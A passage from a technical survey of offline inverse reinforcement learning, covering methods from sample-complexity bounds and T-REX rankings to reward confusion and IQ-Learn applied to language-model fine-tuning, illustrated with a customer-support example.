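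These figures are worst-case guarantees, so they are more useful for showing what makes a problem hard than for planning a project. Zhao and colleagues reduce the first row's figure to about 10 million if the log consists of complete expert trajectories, we evaluate only the expert's policy, and the candidate rewards stay between −1 and 1. Abbeel and Ng's formula gave about 12,000 chats, but it covers only the learned policy's return and assumes a reward made of ten known features.

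Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of H² · S · C\* ÷ ε² episodes, multiplied by the number of states or actions, whichever is smaller. Poor coverage therefore raises this minimum in direct proportion. They conclude that, apart from the factor log N, offline IRL needs about as much data as offline reinforcement learning with a known reward.

Lazzati and colleagues object that this guarantee is demanding because it requires the log to come from a policy close to the expert's. They point out that a log of the expert's actions is always enough to construct at least one reward that makes the expert optimal, namely 0 for those actions and −1 for all others. That is true, but this is the kind of reward they describe in their own bitter lesson.

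### Learning a model of the world

One practical remedy is to add transitions from other sources. The shop may have chats by trainees, which provide little evidence of the experienced agent's goals but a lot about how customers respond. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) use such data to build a simulator as part of a two-stage method called Offline ML-IRL.

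The method first trains several neural networks to predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. For each state and action, the most uncertain prediction determines a penalty. The method then alternates between improving a policy inside the simulator, where the policy receives the current reward minus the penalty, and updating the reward. The reward is updated as in maximum-entropy IRL, except that the policy's behaviour comes from the simulator.

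Zeng and colleagues prove that the extra transitions need only include enough examples of the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there. The guarantee covers how well the resulting policy predicts the expert's actions, but not whether the reward is correct for actions the expert avoids.

The experiments tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations and extra transitions from D4RL, a standard collection of logged robot data. Its "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and its "medium-expert" data mix these with expert behaviour. The table gives average returns.

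| Robot | Extra transitions | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | ValueDICE | Behaviour cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 841 | 1,125 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 623 | 1,125 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 3,989 | 237 | 3,191 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 960 | 3,191 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 3,015 | 3,073 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
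| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 3,350 | 3,073 | 2,801 | 3,512 |

Offline ML-IRL did best on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with every kind of extra data, but never on Hopper. With medium data on Hopper, it did worse than behaviour cloning, which ignores the extra transitions. On Half-Cheetah, better coverage of the expert's states raised Offline ML-IRL's score from 7,641 to 11,231, as the theory predicts. Zeng and colleagues left out IQ-Learn's results because its performance was unstable.

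CLARE (Yue et al., 2023) also learns a simulator, but it builds caution into the reward, raising it for demonstrated and well-covered transitions and lowering it for simulated ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute its low scores to the mixture of data. CLARE tries to match the combined behaviour in the log, so it learns a mediocre policy when most of the transitions come from mediocre policies. Yue and colleagues reported much better results in their own experiments, so CLARE may be sensitive to the balance between expert and other data.

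Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a recovered reward is useful on data without rewards. They learned a reward from the medium-expert data and used it to label every transition in another D4RL dataset, "medium-replay", which contains experience a policy collected during training. They then ran ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the labelled transitions. The resulting policies did about as well as policies learned by running Offline ML-IRL directly on that dataset. For a shop, this would mean learning a reward from one agent's chats and using it to score the other agents' chats. But both datasets had the same robots and physics, so we can't tell from this test whether the reward would still work if the environment changed.

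### Conservative Q-functions

Other methods build the caution into the Q-function. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) explains why this is necessary. A learned Q-function will overrate some actions, and the policy will then choose them. In online learning, the policy tries these actions and receives lower rewards than predicted, which corrects the error. Offline, the errors remain and build up because each Q-value is used to estimate the ones before it.

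Jarboui and Perchet described their algorithm as the first for offline IRL. It trains a generator to imitate the states and actions that the current policy would reach, so that a discriminator can compare them with the expert's without new interaction. They trained the policy with an existing method that deliberately learns low Q-values for unfamiliar actions.

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

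penalty = log of the sum over actions of exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, logged action)

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty of V(s) − Q(s, logged action). This is the same behaviour cloning loss that appears in offline IQ-Learn, so the method amounts to reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning added. Suppose a replacement has a Q-value of 2, a refund has a Q-value of 1, and the log contains a replacement. V(s) is then 2.31, so the penalty is 0.31. If the network mistakenly gives an untried phone call a Q-value of 5, the penalty rises to 3.07, and training pushes the call's value down much harder than the refund's.

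*BiCQL-ML* (2025) applies the idea to IRL. It alternates between learning a conservative Q-function for the current reward and changing the reward to increase the Q-values of the expert's actions relative to others. It doesn't need a separate policy or a simulator. But as with every form of pessimism, an untried action gets a low value because there are no data on it. If the learned reward discourages phone calls, we can't conclude that the agent thought them a bad idea.

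### Removing the loop

All these methods except Zhao and colleagues' and the feasible-set algorithms still alternate between updating a reward and updating a policy or Q-function. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this alternation with a sequence of separate steps for continuous actions, such as the position of a robot's hand.

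Chen and colleagues start with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into expert actions by removing the noise a little at a time. To do this, it has to learn in which direction to move an action to make it more typical of the expert. If the expert is noisily optimal, the soft Q-function rises in the same direction, because log π(a|s) and Q(s,a) differ only by V(s), which doesn't depend on the action. They train a Q-function to match the slopes given by the diffusion policy, and also require it to score an expert action slightly higher than small variations of that action. A second network then estimates the soft value, V(s).

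Slopes don't determine height, so the result could be too high or too low by a different amount in each state. Potential shaping creates the same ambiguity. The next step estimates a correction for each state, and the last step calculates the reward from Q and the value of the next state, as in IQ-Learn.

Across tasks including a maze, a simulated kitchen and pushing a T-shaped block into place, the method was usually two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives, and recovered rewards at least as well as the best of them. This saves computation, but the slopes come from actions near the expert's, so the method has no more information than earlier methods about actions far from those in the log.

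### The same problem in economics

Economists had been estimating rewards from fixed records for a decade before Russell named the IRL problem. In 1987, John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace a bus's engine. Rust wanted to infer from about ten years of records how Zurcher weighed the cost of a new engine against the rising cost of running an old one.

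Rust's model is a dynamic discrete choice model. He assumed that Zurcher chose optimally but also considered factors missing from the records, such as a mechanic's report about a noisy engine or the shop's stock levels. If these factors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), exactly as in maximum-causal-entropy IRL. In Rust's model, however, the randomness represents the unrecorded factors instead of mistakes.

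Rust knew that replacing an engine sets its mileage back to zero, even at mileages where Zurcher had never replaced one, so coverage was not a serious problem for him. Computation was a bigger obstacle. An inner loop found the best replacement policy for each guess at the costs, and an outer loop adjusted the costs to make Zurcher's decisions more probable. Offline ML-IRL has the same two levels, but uses neural networks instead of a table of mileages.

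Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to avoid the inner loop, which searches for the best policy under each candidate reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between the Q-values of those choices, so observed frequencies contain information about the future as the decision-maker saw it. Their method first estimates the choice probabilities from these frequencies, then uses them to calculate the value of continuing to behave as in the data. The method needs more data because it requires reliable frequencies in every relevant state. In the log of ten chats with no voucher, the estimated probability of a voucher is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

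The two fields have recently begun to merge. A 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues treats dynamic discrete choice and offline maximum-entropy IRL as one problem. It trains neural networks directly on the logged transitions, without first estimating the transition probabilities that the methods of Rust and of Hotz and Miller needed. It relies on an "anchor" action whose reward is known. Economists have long used such anchors, often by setting the reward of one option to zero in every state. The anchor determines which reward function the method returns, so that function will be wrong if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong.

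### Route choice at the scale of Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL deals with route choice. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024), Barnes and colleagues learned from recorded trips how travellers weigh travel time against other features of a route. They worked with a worldwide road network of hundreds of millions of states, whereas Ziebart and colleagues had done this for one city with about 300,000 road segments.

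They made this tractable by dividing the world into regions and training a separate reward for each, so that many machines could work in parallel. They also compressed the road graph to reduce the number of states, and started the value calculations from good initial guesses. Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, limits the most compute-intensive calculation, which models a noisily optimal traveller considering every possible route. It uses this model for the first few decisions of a trip and a faster shortest-path search for the rest. A longer horizon makes the model more realistic but increases the compute needed for training.

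The resulting policies improved route quality by 16 to 24% over the existing method, judged by agreement with the routes people took. The largest model had 360 million parameters, enough to adjust the reward of individual road segments. In Nottingham, the map had wrongly marked a useful road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Travellers kept using the road, so the model learned to give it a high reward, which corrected the error.

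The researchers worked in unusually favourable conditions, with an enormous number of recorded trips and a map that showed where every turn leads, including turns that nobody in the data took. Even so, the model could correct the reward for the gated road only because people drove on it, and an equally good road with no recorded trips would have kept its mistaken penalty.

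## Can a reward be learned from poor demonstrations with no recorded actions?

Suppose a support agent answers one recurring complaint with a voucher 60% of the time and a replacement 40% of the time, although replacements serve customers much better. Maximum-entropy IRL then assigns vouchers a reward 0.41 higher than replacements, and a policy that maximises this reward sends only vouchers.

Standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does well, so it treats a consistent bad habit as a preference. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which instead learns a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations. Someone has to rank them from worst to best. If a supervisor ranks the chats with replacements above the chats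 with vouchers, the reward has to favour replacements, even if they are rare. T-REX doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, because its reward depends only on states.

### Learning from a ranking

A neural network gives each state a reward r(s), and the sum of these rewards along a trajectory is its predicted return J. For a pair in which trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, T-REX computes

P(j beats i) = exp J(j) ÷ (exp J(i) + exp J(j))

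loss = −log P(j beats i), summed over the ranked pairs

If the predicted returns are 2 for the worse chat and 3 for the better one, the probability of the correct ranking is e³ ÷ (e² + e³), or 73%, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the two returns were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits every unranked log, gives every pair a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, so one ranked pair is enough to reject it.

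Twelve demonstrations contain only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so T-REX trains on thousands of shorter pieces. It picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a piece of equal length from each, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some labels will be wrong, since a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. For most of the video games in their tests, Brown and colleagues also made the piece from the better demonstration start at least as late in the game as the other piece. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, and it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

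The reward can then rate behaviour that is better than anything in the log. If the supervisor ranks chats by how many of a customer's problems they solved, and the best solved three, the network may learn to give a point for each solved problem. It would then score a chat that solved five higher than any demonstration. The ranking doesn't guarantee this, because a network that counts apologies might fit the same order.

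The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, and developers use the same loss to train reward models for language models. They replace the two trajectories with two answers to one prompt, and the network usually scores each complete answer instead of adding up scores for states. The comparisons usually come from people judging answers that a model wrote for that purpose, whereas T-REX gets its comparisons by ranking the trajectories in an existing log.

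### What T-REX achieved

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from agents that were still learning to play and ranked the demonstrations by true score. They hid the on-screen score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it couldn't read them. In a second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of the same demonstrations and chose the better one. The researchers collected six judgements for each pair and used the most common answer.

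| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Correct crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

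With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL, which had access to the actions, did worse than T-REX in every game except Hero, where both scored zero. The T-REX scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three training runs.

Hero requires the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several goals. T-REX had similar trouble when the demonstrations came from novice human players. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, and below the players' average in Ms Pacman, though it beat the best human demonstration in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

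Brown and colleagues tested how much ranking error T-REX can tolerate by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking for the simulated robot Hopper. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs, or about five of 36, were in the wrong order. This figure is not a general limit. With the crowd rankings, T-REX still did well on Beam Rider when 37% of the labels were wrong, but it did worse than the best demonstration on Pong, where only 20% were wrong.

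T-REX can also work without human judgements if the demonstrator improves over time. Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent produced them, counting later ones as better. In the worst set of Hopper demonstrations, the best one covered a distance of 3.7. The policy learned from the time-based ranking covered 10.7, compared with 15.1 using the true ranking. A shop could rank a trainee's chats over twelve months in the same way. But if the shop changed its courier in the sixth month, the learned reward might be higher for chats that mention the new courier.

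T-REX learns only the reward offline, as a classification problem. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning over 50 million frames of new play.

A high score also doesn't show that the learned reward was accurate. On Q\*bert, the predicted returns for unseen games corresponded poorly to the true ones, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to earn points repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. On Pong, the reward learned by T-REX favored long games without a decisive win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the demonstrations, but another part of the method also favors long games. Because T-REX compares pieces of equal length, the ranking can't determine whether a longer game is better. Before training the policy, the researchers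 converted each reward to a number between 0 and 1, so every extra frame adds to the total reward.

### What missing actions cost

Most other methods that learn from observations try to copy the demonstrator. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, do this by filling in the missing actions. The learner first tries random actions in its own environment and trains an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. It then uses the model to label each pair of successive states in the demonstrations with the most probable action, and trains a policy to imitate the labelled demonstrations. The learner can gather this experience before it sees any demonstration and use the same model for many tasks. It can also optionally act with the cloned policy, use the new experience to improve the model, and clone again.

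This approach needs no reward, but it has the usual weakness of copying poor demonstrations. In the T-REX experiments, it did worse than the average demonstration in all eight Atari games. Its inverse model was trained on 20,000 random steps, which may have included few of the situations a better player reaches.

*Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) reduces the need for interaction by first learning a policy over invented action labels. If a log shows order statuses changing from "complaint open" to either "refunded" or "replaced", a model can learn offline that there are two kinds of action and how often each occurs. The model then needs only limited interaction to match each label to a real action.

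Torabi and colleagues also proposed GAIfO (generative adversarial imitation from observation) in 2018. It adapts GAIL so that the discriminator compares pairs of successive states, which means the demonstrations don't need actions. Like GAIL, it needs new behaviour from the policy.

IQ-Learn has a state-only form as well. Garg and colleagues keep the demonstrator's states but replace the demonstrator's actions with those of the current policy:

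maximise over Q: the average, over the demonstrator's states and the policy's actions, of φ(Q(s,a) − γ · average V(s′)) − (1 − γ) · average V(s₀)

The next state s′ now has to follow from the policy's action. The log records only what followed the demonstrator's unknown action, so the learner needs either an environment to try actions in or a model of the transitions. Garg and colleagues tested this form online. With one demonstration on Hopper, it scored 2,507 without actions, while ordinary IQ-Learn scored 3,546 with them. With ten demonstrations, the scores were 3,465 and 3,529, so more demonstrations made up for nearly all of the loss on this task, but only while the learner could interact with the simulator.

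Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, removed the interaction by using a second log. Their method, SMODICE, takes a small set of expert states without actions and a larger log of unknown quality with actions. It aims to visit states as often as the expert does while staying close to the behaviour in the larger log. Training has three separate steps:

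1. A discriminator learns to distinguish expert states from states in the larger log. Its output gives the reward R(s) = log(expert frequency of s ÷ frequency of s in the larger log).
2. A value function V learns which transitions in the larger log lead towards states with high rewards.
3. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the larger log, giving more weight to a transition the more R(s) + γV(s′) exceeds V(s).

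If "customer satisfied" makes up 20% of the expert's states and 5% of those in the larger log, its reward is ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The derivation assumes that the larger log includes every state the expert visits. SMODICE needs only shared states, so it can also learn from an expert whose abilities differ from the agent's. In a small grid world, the expert moved diagonally and the agent could move only horizontally and vertically. SMODICE still learned an optimal policy for the agent, using a larger log of random behaviour.

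The SMODICE reward is useful for imitation but is weak evidence of what the expert values. If "customer satisfied" made up 40% of the larger log instead of 5%, its reward would fall from 1.39 to −0.69, even though the expert's behaviour and goals had not changed.

Without recorded actions, a learned reward also can't account for any part of an action that doesn't affect the next state. For example, an order's status may change to "refunded" after a kind message or a rude one, and a reward based on the status would be the same for both. In the robot experiments with T-REX, Brown and colleagues had to add a standard penalty for large joint forces by hand. Complete text transcripts don't have this problem, because each state contains the tokens that produced it.

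### Producing a ranking automatically

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, unless the demonstrations come from a learner that improves over time. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX, which generates the ranking automatically, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX first clones the demonstrator. It then makes worse versions of the clone by replacing some of its actions with random ones, records how each version behaves, and ranks the recordings by the amount of noise, with the least noisy ranked highest. Finally, it learns a reward from the ranking, as T-REX does.

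D-REX assumes that the cloned policy is clearly better than a random one and that more noise makes it worse. The cloning step needs a log with recorded actions. The noisy clones must also act in the environment, so even the reward learning is not offline. If a shop's cloned policy offers replacements, random replies will do so less often, and the ranking will favour replacements. But noise will also reduce a consistent bad habit, such as asking for the order number twice, so the ranking will favour that habit too.

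With one demonstration for each robot and ten for each Atari game, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 973, while the demonstration scored 188. It did worse only on Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. As with T-REX, the scores come from the best of three runs. The largest gain was on Q\*bert, where D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On the other Atari games, it beat the best demonstration by an average of 39%.

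The researchers also analysed when a learned reward can lead to a policy better than the demonstrator, and found that a poor demonstrator is easier to outperform than a good one. If the reward is wrong by at most e in any state and the learned policy matches the optimal policy's feature expectations, the policy is certain to outperform a demonstrator whose return is more than 2e ÷ (1 − γ) below the best possible. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the shortfall must exceed 2 points.

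Ranking the demonstrations narrows down the possible rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a boundary. If the boundaries were random, each comparison would halve the remaining possibilities on average, and seven would remove 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap far more, so the 66 pairs from 12 demonstrations contain much less information than 66 independent judgements about random behaviour.

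*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) criticises D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Suppose three recordings have 0%, 1% and 100% noise. Although 1% noise should do almost no harm, the loss pulls the return of the middle recording to halfway between the other two, just as it would if that recording had 50% noise.

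In ten games and robot tasks, they found that performance fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased. A sigmoid function fitted this curve almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, uses AIRL to learn a first reward and policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the results with the first reward and fits a sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a second reward so that each recording's return matches the curve:

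loss = the average of (predicted return − value of the curve at that noise level)²

On three simulated robots, SSRR's predicted returns correlated with the true returns at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. SSRR's policies improved on the demonstrations by an average of 141 to 192%, depending on the robot, compared with 39 to 89% for D-REX. A real robot trained with SSRR also learned a table-tennis stroke, and it hit the ball back 32% faster than the people who had demonstrated the stroke.

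SSRR needs recorded actions, and it needs more interaction than D-REX because AIRL also requires interaction. It also uses the first reward to measure how quickly performance falls. If that reward favours a demonstrator's bad habit, the fitted curve will be smooth but measure the wrong thing.

Random noise is also a limited source of bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that its effect depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that it produces only some kinds of poor behaviour. For example, a noisy customer-support policy sends irrelevant replies, whereas a bad human agent may write fluent, polite replies that never solve the problem.

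### Logs of mixed quality

A large log often contains the work of many people, some much better than others. If someone has identified a few experts, their chats can guide learning from the rest. DemoDICE (2022) and SMODICE both combine a small expert set with a larger log of unknown quality, but only DemoDICE needs the experts' actions. DemoDICE runs entirely offline, but it assumes that the chosen experts are worth imitating.

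Other methods estimate each demonstrator's skill from the log. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe one called ILEED, which learns a policy and each demonstrator's skill in each state at the same time, without interaction. ILEED assumes that unskilled behaviour means choosing actions uniformly at random. An agent who always sends vouchers breaks this assumption, because their mistakes are consistent.

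Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, allows for consistent mistakes. It assumes that each demonstrator's behaviour is a mixture of the same good policy and the same bad policy, in different proportions. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state and action, and uses the predictions to work out which actions are good.

For example, suppose that Ana and Ben wrote equal numbers of replies, and that 80% of Ana's and 20% of Ben's came from the good policy. If a reply has probability x of being good, then

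P(Ana wrote it) = 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x)

If the classifier gives Ana a 65% chance of having written a reply, x is 0.75. In practice the proportions are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts with random guesses and alternates between scoring the replies and updating its estimate of each person's skill. We can't tell from the log alone which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping them and changing 80% to 20% gives exactly the same data. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to label at least one example.

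The score x is then converted into a reward, −log(1 − x), which is 1.39 for the reply above. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on this reward, and the policy's behaviour helps refine the scores. In simulated control tasks, LEOS-IL did about as well as methods trained only on the good part of the data, even when just 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was good. Pan and colleagues point out that accurate scores don't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may concentrate on a few high-scoring actions and neglect the rest of the task.

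The assumption of two shared policies is strong for a shop. If Ana works days and Ben works nights, the classifier may identify Ben by the kinds of complaint that arrive at night. LEOS-IL would then treat those complaints as evidence of poor work.

The methods differ in what they need besides the demonstrations:

| Method | Information about quality | Recorded actions | New interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
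| T-REX | A ranking, or a learner's progress over time | Not needed | To train the policy |
| D-REX | Noise added to a cloned policy | Needed | For the reward and the policy |
| SSRR | Noise, plus a first reward from AIRL | Needed | For the reward and the policy |
| SMODICE | A set of expert states | Needed only in the larger log | None |
| DemoDICE | A set of expert demonstrations | Needed | None |
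| ILEED | Who produced each demonstration | Needed | None |
| LEOS-IL | Who produced each demonstration, plus at least one expert label | Needed | To train the policy and refine the reward |

### Rewards that depend on accidental features

A ranking shows which trajectories are better but not why. Suppose a shop's best agents work in the morning and begin chats with "Good morning". A reward that gives credit for those words will rank most chats correctly, including chats outside the training data, but a policy trained on it will say "Good morning" to customers even at night. Researchers call this causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning.

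In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does to a cloned policy, but used the true reward to label pairs of the resulting trajectories. They then trained reward networks with the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX, using 52,326 comparisons for each, so a lack of labels was not the obstacle.

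| Task | Correct on unseen pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy moved far faster than anything in that data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front in nearly every demonstration. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance, so the robot got a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the successful one, so poor reinforcement learning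 did not cause the failures.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on. Noisier labels led to worse policies, even though accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. In one comparison, networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than networks trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

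Hiding information from the reward network caused an even clearer failure. When the network couldn't see the food in a feeding test, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed that information. A shop that hides refund amounts from its reward model could have the same problem if its supervisors considered those amounts when ranking chats.

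Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the failure, so the results don't measure how common it is. T-REX did well in most of its Atari games with only 66 ranked pairs per game. But the experiments do show that many correctly ranked examples, and high accuracy on more examples of the same kind, are not enough to prevent the failure. Tien and colleagues recommend wider data coverage, which is possible with a fixed log only if it already contains the right variety. They also recommend collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which means the learning is no longer offline. When they tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty.

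## Why might offline learning suit language models?

When a language model writes a single reply, we always know what an action leads to, because the next state is the existing text plus the chosen token. A robot that learns from a fixed log, by contrast, can't tell what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently. The case for offline learning also depends on two practical claims, that good written examples are plentiful and that generating new text during training is slow. If both hold, sampling from the model may not add enough to justify the time it takes.

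### Known transitions, plentiful examples and slow sampling

Because each token leads to a known next state, IQ-Learn doesn't have to average over possible next states, and random outcomes don't bias its squared penalty. We can also work out what text an untried token would produce and have the network estimate that text's value.

That estimate is still a guess. Suppose every reply in the support log opens with "I'm sorry". We know what text results from opening with "Unfortunately" instead, but not how the agent would have continued it or whether the agent avoided that opening on purpose.

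Small errors can also accumulate. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) describes a simplified model in which each token has a probability ε of turning the text into something unlike the training data. The chance of writing n tokens without such an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, the chance is 45% for an 80-token reply and less than 1% for a 500-token reply. Supervised fine-tuning uses only demonstrated text, so it teaches the model little about what to write after an error.

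Some tasks have far more examples than others. The WMT22 translation dataset contains 285 million examples, but the support log contains one agent's chats from one year. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on a small curated dataset often overfits to the most common patterns and neglects rarer ones. A model fine-tuned on the support log might offer replacements almost every time because the agent usually did.

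Sampling is slow, but not prohibitively so. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues timed several methods on three sizes of T5, a family of Google language models, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The table gives milliseconds per training step.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
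| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling, for online methods | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

On T5-base, an IQ-Learn update takes only 4% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but adding sampling makes each step more than three times as long. On T5-XL, the update takes 31% longer than fine-tuning, and sampling more than doubles the total time. The IRL methods used larger batches, which may explain some of the difference between the updates. Developers can reduce the delay from sampling by doing it on separate machines, or by storing and reusing generated texts, as Cundy and Ermon do.

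### IQ-Learn as fine-tuning with a penalty

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote IQ-Learn to show what it adds to ordinary fine-tuning. They start from the goal of matching the demonstrator's state-action distribution, with an entropy bonus of weight λ:

minimise over π: distance(ρ_π, ρ_demo) − λH(π)

As in IQ-Learn's original derivation, they turn this into a search for a reward and use a telescoping sum to replace the policy's own states with logged ones. This gives

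minimise over r: E_demo[f\*(−r) + r − λ log π_r(a|s)]

Here π_r is the noisily optimal policy for the reward r, and the choice of distance determines the function f\*. For the χ² divergence, f\*(t) = t²/4 + t, so f\*(−r) = r²/4 − r. The linear terms cancel, leaving

E_demo[r²/4 − λ log π_r(a|s)]

The next step is to express the reward in terms of the policy and the soft value. With entropy weight λ, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′). If we measure values in units of λ, so that V = λv, every term in the reward has a factor of λ. Substituting this into the objective, dividing by λ and absorbing the factor of 1/4 into λ gives

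loss = E_demo[−log π(a|s) + λ · (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′))²]

The first term is the loss for supervised fine-tuning. The second is a temporal-difference penalty, which compares the value of the current text with the value one token later. Setting λ = 0 leaves only the fine-tuning loss. *Beyond Imitation* also shows that fine-tuning is equivalent to a reduced form of the IQ-Learn objective when γ = 1. The new loss is the earlier offline IQ-Learn objective in different variables, with λ in place of 1/(4α).

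Suppose the model gives the next demonstrated token a probability of 50%, the current text has a value of 2, the text after that token has a value of 1.5, and γ is 1. The fine-tuning loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The expression in brackets is 2 − 0.69 − 1.5 = −0.19, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.004. If the text after the token had a value of 0.5 instead, the penalty would be 0.065. Training can reduce the penalty by changing either value or the token's probability, so what comes later can affect how the model learns the current token.

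One network provides both the policy and the values. A language model computes a number for each possible next token, and Wulfmeier and colleagues treat these numbers as Q-values. Because the token probabilities don't fix the overall level of Q, the values start out arbitrary. Training begins with a short period of ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty may have less influence than the formula suggests. If the log contains one reply per prompt and the model can treat every text separately, it can give every demonstrated token a probability of 1 and every text a value of 0, which reduces both terms to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same solution, so any benefit from the penalty must come from how the network generalises between texts or from stopping training before it reaches that solution.

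If a prompt has several demonstrated replies, the penalty makes the best policy spread its choices more evenly, as in the earlier example of the recurring complaint, where α = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

### Accuracy and diversity

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared offline IQ-Learn with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with an entropy bonus, and GAIL. They trained the T5 models on XSUM (news articles with short summaries) and GSM8k (school maths problems). They also trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on GSM8k, WMT22 and TLDR (online posts with summaries). The T5 models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

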